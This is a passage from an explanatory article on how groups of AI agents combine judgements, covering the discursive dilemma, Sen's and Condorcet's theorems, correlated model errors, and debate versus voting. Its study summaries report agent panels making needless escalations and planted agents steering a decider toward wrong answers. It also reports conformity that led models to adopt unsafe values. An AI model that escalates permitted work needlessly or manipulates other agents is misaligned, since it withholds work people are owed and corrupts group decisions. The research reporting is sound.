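The example of the three drones shows why. Two drones accept that the wind is low, two that the pad is clear, and two that these are not both true. The last two conditions of the theorem require the group to accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and rejecting them all means claiming that the wind is low and the pad is clear while denying each one.

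The proof extends to any larger odd number of drones. We can add drones in pairs, one that answers yes to both questions and one that answers no to both, and the three propositions will still have equal support. With an even number of drones, suppose half answer yes to both questions and half answer no to both. The claim that both conditions are met then has as much support as its denial, so the group must accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

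Later researchers showed that weaker conditions also force a rule to be a dictatorship when the propositions are linked as closely as the drones' are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains, the rule only has to meet the first two conditions above, judge each proposition separately, and follow any unanimous judgement. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows from this result.

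Combining numerical estimates can also produce inconsistent results. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which would make GDP €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging can cause the same problem, because the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products.

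Dietrich and List also connect consistency to manipulation. They call a rule manipulable if an agent can move the group's answer on any question towards its own by giving a false report. A rule that accepts all consistent reports and cannot be manipulated has to decide each question separately. But when three or more questions are linked, such a rule cannot always give consistent answers if it also treats agents alike and favours no answer in advance. A group that wants consistent answers and keeps these other conditions therefore has to accept some opportunities for manipulation.

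### Three ways to reach a consistent answer

The *premise-based* procedure takes majority votes on the wind and the pad and derives the decision from the results. Here, the drones land. Drone 2 thinks this is a mistake and can prevent it by falsely reporting high wind. Drone 3 can do the same by falsely reporting a blocked pad. Agents have a reason to lie like this if they have a stake in the decision, but not if they care only about getting the premises right.

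In the *conclusion-based* procedure, the drones vote only on whether to land, and the result is that they stay in the air. This is an ordinary vote between two options, so no drone can bring the decision closer to its own judgement by lying. But the drones reach no collective judgement about the wind or the pad, so the result doesn't show whether they should wait for calmer weather or send a robot to clear the pad.

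A *distance-based* procedure chooses the consistent set of answers that differs least from the drones' reports, much as Kemeny's rule does with rankings. It developed out of methods that computer scientists use to merge conflicting databases. The table counts the answers on which each possible result differs from each drone's report:

| Possible result | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
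| Low wind, clear pad, land | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Low wind, blocked pad, don't land | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| High wind, clear pad, don't land | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| High wind, blocked pad, don't land | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first three results tie, so the tie-break decides. If it favours landing, drone 2 can prevent the landing by copying drone 3's report, which reduces the total for the third result to 2. A tie-break against landing stops this trick with three drones but not always with more. Suppose three of seven drones submit the same report as drone 1, two the same as drone 2, and two the same as drone 3. Landing wins with a total of 8 against 10 for its closest rivals. If one of the drones that reported a blocked pad copies drone 3's report instead, landing ties at 8 with the third result, and the tie-break keeps the drones in the air.

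Distance-based procedures can also require a lot of computation when there are many questions. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, calls the amount of computation needed to combine judgements a serious shortcoming of the approach, though one that better algorithms might reduce.

The premise-based procedure gives the drones reasons for their decision and is probably the best of the three if one owner programs them all to report honestly. If the drones have different owners with a stake in the landing, the conclusion-based procedure is safer. Apart from consistency, the choice also depends on which procedure is more likely to give the right answer.

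In some problems, it isn't obvious which questions are the premises. Dietrich and List mention the economy and the climate, where many variables affect one another, and warn that the result can depend on which ones the group picks as premises. A group can also settle the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers constrain later ones. If the drones vote first on landing and then on the wind, they reject landing and accept that the wind is low. They must then conclude that the pad is blocked, although two of the three reported it clear, and might send a robot to clear an empty pad.

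Majority voting sometimes works without these changes. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority judgements are consistent if the agents can be ordered from left to right so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of agents, the majority then agrees with the middle agent on every proposition, and that agent's judgements are consistent. The three drones can't be ordered this way. They could be, with drone 2 in the middle, if drone 3 had reported high wind and a blocked pad.

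### Sen's theorem

The parts of a joint action may belong to different agents. A company may agree to vote on a shared plan but insist on controlling its own robots. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that even a little individual control can conflict with unanimity. No rule that accepts every combination of rankings can meet both of the following conditions and always avoid a cycle in the group's preferences:

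- If every agent prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- At least two agents each have the final say over at least one pair of plans.

Suppose two robots share a narrow corridor, and each controls its own speed. The table shows how many minutes each robot loses:

| Plan | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive slowly | 2 | 2 |
| Only robot 1 drives fast | 1 | 4 |
| Only robot 2 drives fast | 4 | 1 |
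| Both drive fast | 3 | 3 |

If both robots drive slowly, robot 1 can save a minute by speeding up. Robot 2 then saves a minute by speeding up too. But both robots would rather drive slowly than both drive fast, so they would agree to return to the first plan. If only robot 2 drives fast, robot 1 would speed up. Every plan therefore loses to another, either because one robot has the right to change it or because both prefer the other plan.

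This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The robots can escape it by both giving up the right to drive fast, but somebody then has to enforce the agreement. The theorem means that designers cannot guarantee both that owners control their own robots and that the system never chooses a plan that everyone likes less than another.

A similar conflict can arise over judgements. Suppose only drones 2 and 3 are flying. Drone 2 has the better wind sensor and drone 3 the better camera, so the group accepts drone 2's judgement about the wind and drone 3's about the pad. Drone 2 thinks the wind is low but the pad is not clear, while drone 3 thinks the pad is clear but the wind is not low. The group therefore concludes that they should land, although both drones think they should not. Overruling them seems reasonable here, because each relies on a claim that the better-equipped drone rejects.

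### Swarms as group agents

A group with consistent judgements and goals of its own starts to look like an agent itself. Franklin and Rachman (2026) published a conversation in *Q&A* with the philosopher Christian List about swarms of AI agents. List said that to count as an agent, a system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A firm can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square does not.

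The discursive dilemma can keep a group from meeting the first condition. The three drones have sensors, a goal and the means to pursue it, but if they vote on every question separately, the group may hold that landing is both permitted and forbidden, and so represent its environment poorly. The voting procedure can therefore affect whether a swarm counts as an agent.

List regards organisations such as firms and the Catholic Church as the first artificial agents, and thinks they offer a template for dealing with AI, though not one that applies directly. Organisations and AI systems can both create what he calls responsibility gaps, where nobody can trace a harm to a particular person. The law partly closes this gap for firms by holding the company liable and making it pay. List asked what the equivalent punishment would be for an AI system, which may have no assets to lose. When Franklin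 raised recent cases of AI agents behaving in worrying ways, List called them scary for society but fascinating to study.

### Are language models consistent as a group?

Slavkovik observed in 2016 that people usually avoid formal procedures for combining judgements and instead talk until they agree, which artificial agents could not yet do. Language models can now hold such discussions, but agreement does not guarantee a sound conclusion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested groups of models on uncontroversial moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After a group discussion, the final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of the cases. The groups tended to lose facts during the discussion, so they could reach a coherent conclusion without the evidence they needed.

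Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026), in *DiscernBench*, tested what happens when a group divides a judgement into parts. Eight language models had to decide whether to comply with a request from a supervisor or colleague, refuse it, or pass it to a higher authority. The 2,400 cases came from real incident reports in fields such as aviation and emergency management. Each model worked in three arrangements:

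| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Unnecessary escalations |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides directly | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One specialist checks policy, hidden harm and oversight, then a final agent decides | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists check one criterion each, then a final agent decides | 55.5% | 28.3% |

An escalation counted as unnecessary if the right answer was to comply or refuse. About half of the increase came with the explicit checks, and the rest with splitting them among three specialists. The final agents often gave a lone specialist too much weight. One model, Mistral Small, followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time. For most models, a simple majority vote among the specialists led to fewer unnecessary escalations.

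A majority vote is not always the right remedy, though. If a request must pass all three checks, one justified objection should stop it, just as a blocked pad should stop the drones from landing. Sheshanarayana and Magar also note that all their specialists looked for risks, so other teams might not become as cautious. The strongest model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

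*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five language-model agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. Discussion led to small gains in "intersubjective consistency", which is higher when agents that agree about the reasons also agree about what to do. The gains varied by topic and were concentrated on practical questions rather than ethical disputes. But this measure compares agents with one another, so it doesn't show whether the group's answers contradict each other. In the drone example, each drone's conclusion follows from its reasons, yet the majority's answers are inconsistent.

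There seem to be no direct tests yet of how often panels of language models fall into the discursive dilemma. A team can guard against it by using a simple program to check the group's answers against a known rule, such as the one for landing. Grandi imagines a similar check for individuals, in which a program that votes for a citizen displays a warning when a vote clashes with the citizen's earlier positions. If a team's check finds a contradiction, the team could hold a new vote or ask a person before acting.

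## Votes as evidence about the best action

If the twenty warehouse robots all want the aisle clear as soon as possible, each ballot is evidence about which plan is fastest.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published the basic result in 1785, in the same essay as his paradox of majority cycles. An odd number of agents choose between two plans, one of which is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

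- *Competence*: each agent picks the correct plan with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half.
- *Independence*: whether one agent is right has no bearing on whether another is.

A majority of three or more agents is then right more often than a single agent, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. Suppose five agents are each right with probability 0.7. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360, and all five with probability 0.168, which adds up to 0.837. If each agent is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single agent:

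| Number of agents | Majority correct if *p* = 0.7 | Majority correct if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 0.154 |

To see why, add two agents to a group of 2*k* + 1. They can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both of them vote against it. They may spoil a correct majority or repair a wrong one, and the net gain in the probability of a correct result is

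*C* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵏ⁺¹ × (2*p* − 1)

where *C* is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from 2*k* + 1. The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. Going from three agents to five at *p* = 0.7 adds 3 × 0.21² × 0.4 = 0.053.

If all five agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as each agent alone.

### Partly shared errors

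Dietrich and Spiekermann (*Jury Theorems*, 2021) describe jury theorems as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make correct decisions. But Dietrich (2008) argues that no single interpretation of the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions.

Suppose three quarters of the questions are ordinary and each agent answers them correctly with probability 0.8. The rest are misleading, and each agent gets them right with probability 0.4. An agent's average accuracy is 0.7, as before. The agents err independently on any given question, but across all questions their errors cluster on the misleading ones. A majority of five is therefore right with probability 0.786 instead of 0.837. A huge group gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy is about 75%.

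*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version. As a group grows, its probability of error approaches the share of cases in which something common to all the agents pushes their accuracy below one half. If nothing ever does, more agents still help, but more slowly. The paper also measures how much a correlation γ between votes reduces the value of extra members. The share of votes for each option fluctuates as much in a group of *n* agents as it would among

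*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents count as about ten. This "effective size" describes only the fluctuation. It doesn't show whether the votes centre on the right answer.

### Voting rules as estimators

For more than two plans, Condorcet supposed that there is a true ranking and that each agent orders each pair correctly with probability *p*, independently of the other pairs. The probability of a set of ballots is then proportional to *p* raised to the number of pairwise judgements that agree with the true ranking, times (1 − *p*) raised to the number that disagree. The ranking that makes the ballots most probable, the *maximum likelihood estimate*, is therefore the one that disagrees with the fewest pairwise judgements. The economist Peyton Young pointed out in 1988 that choosing this ranking is Kemeny's rule.

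In the earlier example of nine robots, the ranking B, C, A disagreed with 11 of the 27 pairwise judgements, and the ranking A, B, C disagreed with 13. If *p* is 0.7, the ballots are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as likely if the true ranking is B, C, A than if it is A, B, C.

The plan at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the plan most likely to be best. To find the plan most likely to be best, the group has to add up, for each plan, the probabilities of the rankings that put it first. Young showed that when *p*, the chance that an agent compares two plans correctly, is barely above one half, the Borda winner is the plan most likely to be best. Borda therefore suits agents whose judgements are very noisy.

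In 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm asked which voting rules pick the most likely winner under at least one model of independent errors. Plurality and Borda do, but no such model exists for Copeland, minimax or instant runoff. If two depots' ballots are independent and plan B is the most likely winner given each set, it must also be the most likely winner given the pooled ballots. As explained earlier, no Condorcet-consistent rule guarantees this agreement with three or more options. These rules don't necessarily perform badly, but they are never the best possible choice when errors are independent.

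With several options, a group can choose well by plurality even if each agent is wrong most of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved this in *Debate or Vote* for independent agents with identical beliefs. If each agent names the right plan with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong plans with probability 0.2, a large group almost certainly picks the right one. But if the agents' mistakes all favour the same wrong plan, that plan gets about 60% of the votes and wins.

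### Weighting votes by competence

Counting votes equally wastes information when some agents are much more reliable than others. When there are two plans and agents make errors independently, the best weight for the vote of an agent with accuracy *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each vote multiplies the odds that its plan is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*), and the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition.

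Suppose one agent is right with probability 0.9 and four others are each right with probability 0.6. The first agent's weight is 2.20, and the others have 0.41 each. The four together weigh only 1.62, so the first agent always decides, and the group is right with probability 0.9, compared with 0.786 under equal votes. Six weaker agents could overrule the first agent, but only if they all agreed.

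Weights make no difference when the agents are about equally accurate. If five agents have accuracies between 0.68 and 0.72, no two of them can outweigh the other three. Setting the weights also requires a record of past decisions with known outcomes. The formula assumes that votes are independent, even when they come from five copies of the same program.

### Diversity against strength in Go

In an early test, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe's *Multi-agent Team Formation* had teams of programs play the board game Go, choosing each move by plurality vote. A team of four to six different programs did better than a team of copies of the strongest program. The team of copies did better than a single copy because its members started from different random seeds and so did not always choose the same move.

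Even a strong program is likely to choose badly in some positions, and its copies are likely to choose badly in the same ones. Invented figures for three kinds of position show how a vote among weaker programs can beat a vote among copies of a strong one. Each figure is the probability of choosing the better of two moves, and the example assumes that errors are independent within each kind of position.

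| Player | Openings | Midgames | Endgames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong program | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| Three copies of it, voting | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.683 |
| Weaker program X | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.633 |
| Weaker program Y | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.633 |
| Weaker program Z | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.633 |
| X, Y and Z, voting | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.736 |

Voting improves the copies' choices in positions where the strong program is good and worsens them where it is bad. In the mixed team, two good programs can outvote the weak one in every kind of position, but the team does worse than the copies if its members are too weak. If X, Y and Z were right with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, their team would average only 0.574, which is below the copies' average.

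### How alike language models' errors are

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *monoculture collapse* for failures that occur when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures, so correlated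 errors may not disappear as models improve.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between the hidden scores that, in their statistical model, determine how each agent votes. The median correlation was 1.00 between repeated samples from one model, and a majority vote among three such samples was almost useless. The average correlation was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families.

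For equally good agents with accuracy *p* and correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited committee in this model is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an unlimited committee is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

Two studies of actual panels found little or no benefit from voting:

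- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of fifteen models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.
- *SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible panel of three from the five best judges in a test of small models. The best panel scored 89.61%, just 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

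In the legal test, weaker models may also have outvoted stronger ones. Weighting votes by competence could partly correct this, but not a mistake that nearly all the models share.

A team that contains many models from one family can count votes by family. Each family takes a majority vote among its own models, then casts one vote in the final count. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses this method for models that interpret images. Suppose five agents from one family always agree, two agents come from two other families, and each family is independently right with probability 0.7. The five agents win every ordinary vote, so the team is right with probability 0.7. Counting by family raises this to 0.784. But family is only a rough guide to which models share errors. After accounting for ability and subject, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family had more strongly correlated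 errors when judging bad items.

Li and Hai's results also suggest that a team should require more than a simple majority when approving a faulty program is four times as bad as rejecting a good one. Choosing the threshold based on how bad each mistake is, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Also accounting for correlations between errors had a smaller effect, reducing the loss further to 50.8.

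### Whether discussion improves the vote

Many systems let language models debate before they vote. Choi and colleagues tested whether debate adds anything to the vote itself. Five agents running on the same model answered questions from seven standard tests, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In one condition, the group simply took the most common first answer. In the others, the agents read each other's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before the count. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers:

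| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the averages exaggerate the harm from debate, because nearly all of the gap comes from arithmetic. On that test, the simple vote scored 99%, against 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other six tests, the vote scored 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote without debate was still about 2.5 points ahead on those six tests. Neither model is close to the best models of 2026, but a larger Qwen model gave similar results on two of the tests.

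Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Suppose an agent's belief is like an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. The agent reads five answers, each of which is right with probability 0.7, and adds a matching ball for each. On average it adds 3.5 balls for the right answer and 1.5 for the wrong one, so the expected share of balls for the right answer stays at 70%. A single debate can move the group toward either answer, but these shifts average to zero.

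This argument assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Choi and colleagues showed how much this assumption matters by forcing agents to keep a right answer once they had found one, which raised Qwen's average accuracy to 82% or more. No real system can do this, because it would need to know the right answers already.

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, found that right answers can be more persuasive than wrong ones. They simulated over 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents, which exchanged short messages over eight rounds, each stating a position and one reason for it. On maths problems with two possible answers, wrong majorities became right more often than the reverse, for all four models tested. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the agents' changes of mind and found that agents with the right answer had more influence on their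 neighbours.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. El and colleagues gave each agent the worked solution to a different maths problem, so the agents had different knowledge to share. A valid step in a maths problem may also be easier to recognise than a correct medical judgement. The main experiment used only 40 maths problems, so the large number of communities does not show that the result holds for many kinds of question. On political statements, which have no agreed correct answer, the discussions shifted majorities rightward more often than leftward.

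Other evidence is less favourable to discussion. No debate in *SLMJury* beat its strongest member. *Superminds Test* (2026) put 2,158 questions to the agents on MoltBook, a social platform for AI agents. Even when agents engaged with a question, the group was less accurate than leading models working alone.

### Conformity and group size

Discussion can also make agents' errors more alike. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make a decision after reading the opinions of five others. They secretly instructed from zero to all five of these agents to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such opponents, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%.

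A plain vote among the five advisers would also fail if three of them backed the same wrong answer. However, the deciding agent was also vulnerable to long arguments, which count no more than short ones in a vote. When a single opponent lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, accuracy fell on most tasks. For Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by about ten percentage points on questions about social bias that contained enough information to settle the answer.

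Agents may conform even when nobody tries to persuade them. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. The simulation then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. If *m* is the lead of one option as a share of the group, an agent chose that option with a probability of about

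½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When 60% of the group favours an option, *m* is 0.2. An agent then joins the majority with a probability of about 60% if β is 1, and 80% if β is 3.5.

For most models, β, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority, fell as the group grew, and above a certain size agreement became extremely unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the majority strongly enough for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. De Marzo cautioned in an interview for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

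If agents influence each other like this before voting, a unanimous result may be very weak evidence. A thousand identical ballots may reflect only a small, random early lead. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that in two follow-up studies the same tendency led models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that never saw the whole group. In each step, two agents each named one of two words, gaining points if the words matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters. To simulate large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history.

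For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference, yet groups of them tended to settle on the same word. The probability of this rose from 60% with three agents to 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and nearly 100% with a thousand. For another pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. An owner who tests one agent, or a team of ten, may therefore fail to predict what a thousand will do. The game had no correct answer and rewarded agreement, so these figures don't measure how often conformity would worsen a factual judgement.

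### Secret ballots and mixed teams

A team can limit conformity by collecting sealed ballots before its agents see each other's answers. The server opens the ballots only after all have arrived. This requires one message per agent and preserves a record of what each agent thought before the others influenced it. It does not correct mistakes that the agents shared from the start.

Agents should still exchange facts, such as news of a flooded spare bay, before they vote. The vote can then be secret, with opinions discussed only afterward. Limiting message length would reduce the influence of agents that write more.

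Discussion after the first vote seems most useful when the vote is close and a good argument is easy to recognise, as in mathematics. After the discussion, the team can hold a second secret vote. Because discussion sometimes makes results worse, the owner should keep both counts and, for decisions with known outcomes, check which vote was right more often.

Secrecy rules out iterative voting, which needs a public tally. But when agents are judging a fact, a tally mainly shows them which answer is popular.

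To choose a mixed team, an owner can test models on questions with known answers and look for accurate models that fail on different questions. The owner should check the team again on fresh questions, because a team may look diverse in a small test by chance. Giving agents different evidence may help more than using different models, for instance if robots look at an obstacle from opposite sides. Mixed teams are also harder for an attacker to take over with a single exploit.

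Counting votes is unnecessary when answers are easy to check. If five agents write programs for the same task, the team can run all five against a set of tests, and a correct program can win even if only one agent wrote it.

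## How language model agents vote in practice

Most teams of language models use very simple decision rules. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) reviews 52 systems. In the most common arrangement, a single agent with a title such as "leader", "judge" or "critic" makes the final decision, often after hearing the other agents' advice. The systems that vote all use plurality, which Zhao and colleagues define to include absolute majority and unanimous consent. One system adds up utilities assigned from outside, and some make no group decision, for instance because the agents work one after another.

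There seems to be no comparable survey of systems from 2026, but researchers still treat majority voting as the standard method to improve on. *EMS* (2026) keeps the majority vote but saves computation by asking the agents one at a time, starting with those it rates as most reliable, and stopping once the remaining votes cannot change the result. If the first five of nine agents agree, the other four do not have to run. The robot teams in DynaHMRC, described earlier, elect their leader by plurality. Newer systems thus seem to differ from older ones more in what they add to the vote than in the voting rule.

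### Ranking rules compared

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether other rules would do better. For each of eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, ten agents independently ranked the possible answers to multiple-choice questions from three standard tests, and a program combined the rankings. One of the six ranking rules was Bucklin, which counts first places, then adds second places and so on until some option has a majority. The table shows the percentage of questions the group answered correctly. MMLU offers four answers per question and MMLU-Pro offers ten.

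| Rule | GPT-4, MMLU | GPT-4, MMLU-Pro | Llama 3 8B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ballot drawn at random | 75.6 | 46.9 | 21.3 |
| Plurality | 82.5 | 47.3 | 22.2 |
| Bucklin | 81.9 | 47.5 | 23.8 |
| Borda | 81.9 | 47.7 | 24.5 |
| Instant runoff | 81.9 | 47.5 | 22.6 |
| Minimax | 81.9 | 47.8 | 23.0 |
| Ranked pairs | 81.9 | 47.7 | 23.4 |

The gap between the best and worst of the six ranking rules never exceeded 2.3 points in any of the 24 combinations of model and test. The figures are averages of five runs, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. One would also expect small gaps from ten copies of the same model. If more than half of the agents rank the same answer first, every rule in the table except Borda and the random draw must choose it.

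Voting helped some models much more than others. The largest gain over a random ballot was 6.9 points, for GPT-4 on MMLU. The three models with 70 to 110 billion parameters never gained more than 0.7 points on any test. Part of GPT-4's gain may have come from correcting errors that the ranking format caused, since even a single GPT-4 voter did much better when it had to score each answer as well as rank it. Score ballots made Llama 3 8B less accurate. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, ten of its score ballots combined were right 44.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for one of its rankings.

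Since so many systems let one agent decide, Zhao and colleagues also tested an agent that read the ten ballots and then chose an answer itself. With GPT-4 on MMLU, this did about as well as plurality, but with Llama 3 8B it did 8.5 points worse than picking one ballot at random. The deciding agent was also easy to mislead. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the real ballots with random ones, the accuracy of Qwen2 72B on ARC-Challenge fell from 86.0% to 36.7%. Counting votes with a program takes less computation than running an extra agent, and it was usually more accurate in these tests.

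Under most of the voting rules, teams of ten GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents also kept their accuracy until about four of them voted at random. Random votes partly cancel out, so four agents that all backed the same wrong answer would probably reduce accuracy more.

The voting rule matters more if a team needs a second choice in case its first one fails. Borda and ranked pairs kept wrong answers out of the top places better than plurality did.

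### Voting compared with talking until agreement

Many teams of agents discuss a problem until they agree, without ever voting. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in teams of three agents, all running on Llama 3 8B or all on Llama 3 70B. Under the consensus rules, the agents took turns improving an answer until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agreed with it. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on their final answers by plurality, by ranking, by dividing points or by approval. The table gives the average score for each family of rules, leaving out approval.

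| Test | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

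Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks, based on the smaller model's results. The larger model's results give this advice little support. With the larger model, the 26-point gap on the murder mysteries disappeared, apparently because the gap came from the smaller model's failure to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. Most of the other gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. The exception is SQuAD 2.0, where voting won by about 13 points with both models. Some questions in that test have no answer in the text. With the smaller model, voting did better on questions with an answer and consensus on those without, so a different mixture of questions could reverse the result.

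The teams also differed in more than their decision rule, since those that voted talked for 3.4 rounds on average and those that sought consensus talked for only 1.4. A single Llama 3 70B agent that reasoned step by step matched or beat plurality voting on four of the six tests.

Approval voting failed because the agents often approved every answer. With the smaller model, 59% of discussions on MMLU ended without a decision. A tie-break would have produced an answer, but when every agent approves every answer, the votes don't affect which one is chosen.

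Independent work before the vote helped more reliably. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average when every agent wrote its own answer before the discussion. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents could not talk and saw only each other's answers from the previous round. This supports the case for sealed first ballots.

In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) again used Llama 3 and added a judge that picks the final answer. The judge, like voting, did better on logic tasks than on knowledge tasks. Changing how much information the voters had at the decision stage made little difference.

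### Voting when interests conflict

The tests so far had correct answers, but *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested three GPT-4o mini agents with conflicting interests. The agents had to divide 100 units of each of three goods, and each agent valued a different good most. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged messages, made proposals and voted. The table shows the total value to the group as a percentage of the maximum possible, averaged over 100 runs, with standard errors.

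| Rule | Average of the first three rounds | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 21.8 ± 2.9 | 48.5 ± 3.9 |
| Majority | 64.1 ± 1.8 | 79.6 ± 0.9 |
| Plurality | 64.2 ± 1.9 | 77.0 ± 1.2 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 79.9 ± 0.8 |
| Ranking | 77.3 ± 1.0 | 78.4 ± 1.5 |
| Dividing points | 68.6 ± 1.6 | 78.5 ± 1.2 |

Rating and ranking led to good divisions sooner, and these early differences are well beyond chance. By the tenth round, only unanimity was clearly worse. In Cho and colleagues' figures, majority voting started slowly but had caught up by the third round, which does not fit their conclusion that it often fails because its threshold is too strict. Unanimity's one advantage was that the agent that did worst got 88% as much value as the agent that did best, compared with 58% to 67% under the other rules.

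The model made more difference than the choice among the other five rules. Under majority voting, the final score ranged from 64% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 97% with Llama 3.1 70B. Scores also varied with group size. Teams of three GPT-4o mini agents reached 80%, teams of four 65% and teams of five 75%. Teams of four probably did worst because they needed three votes for a majority, as many as teams of five.

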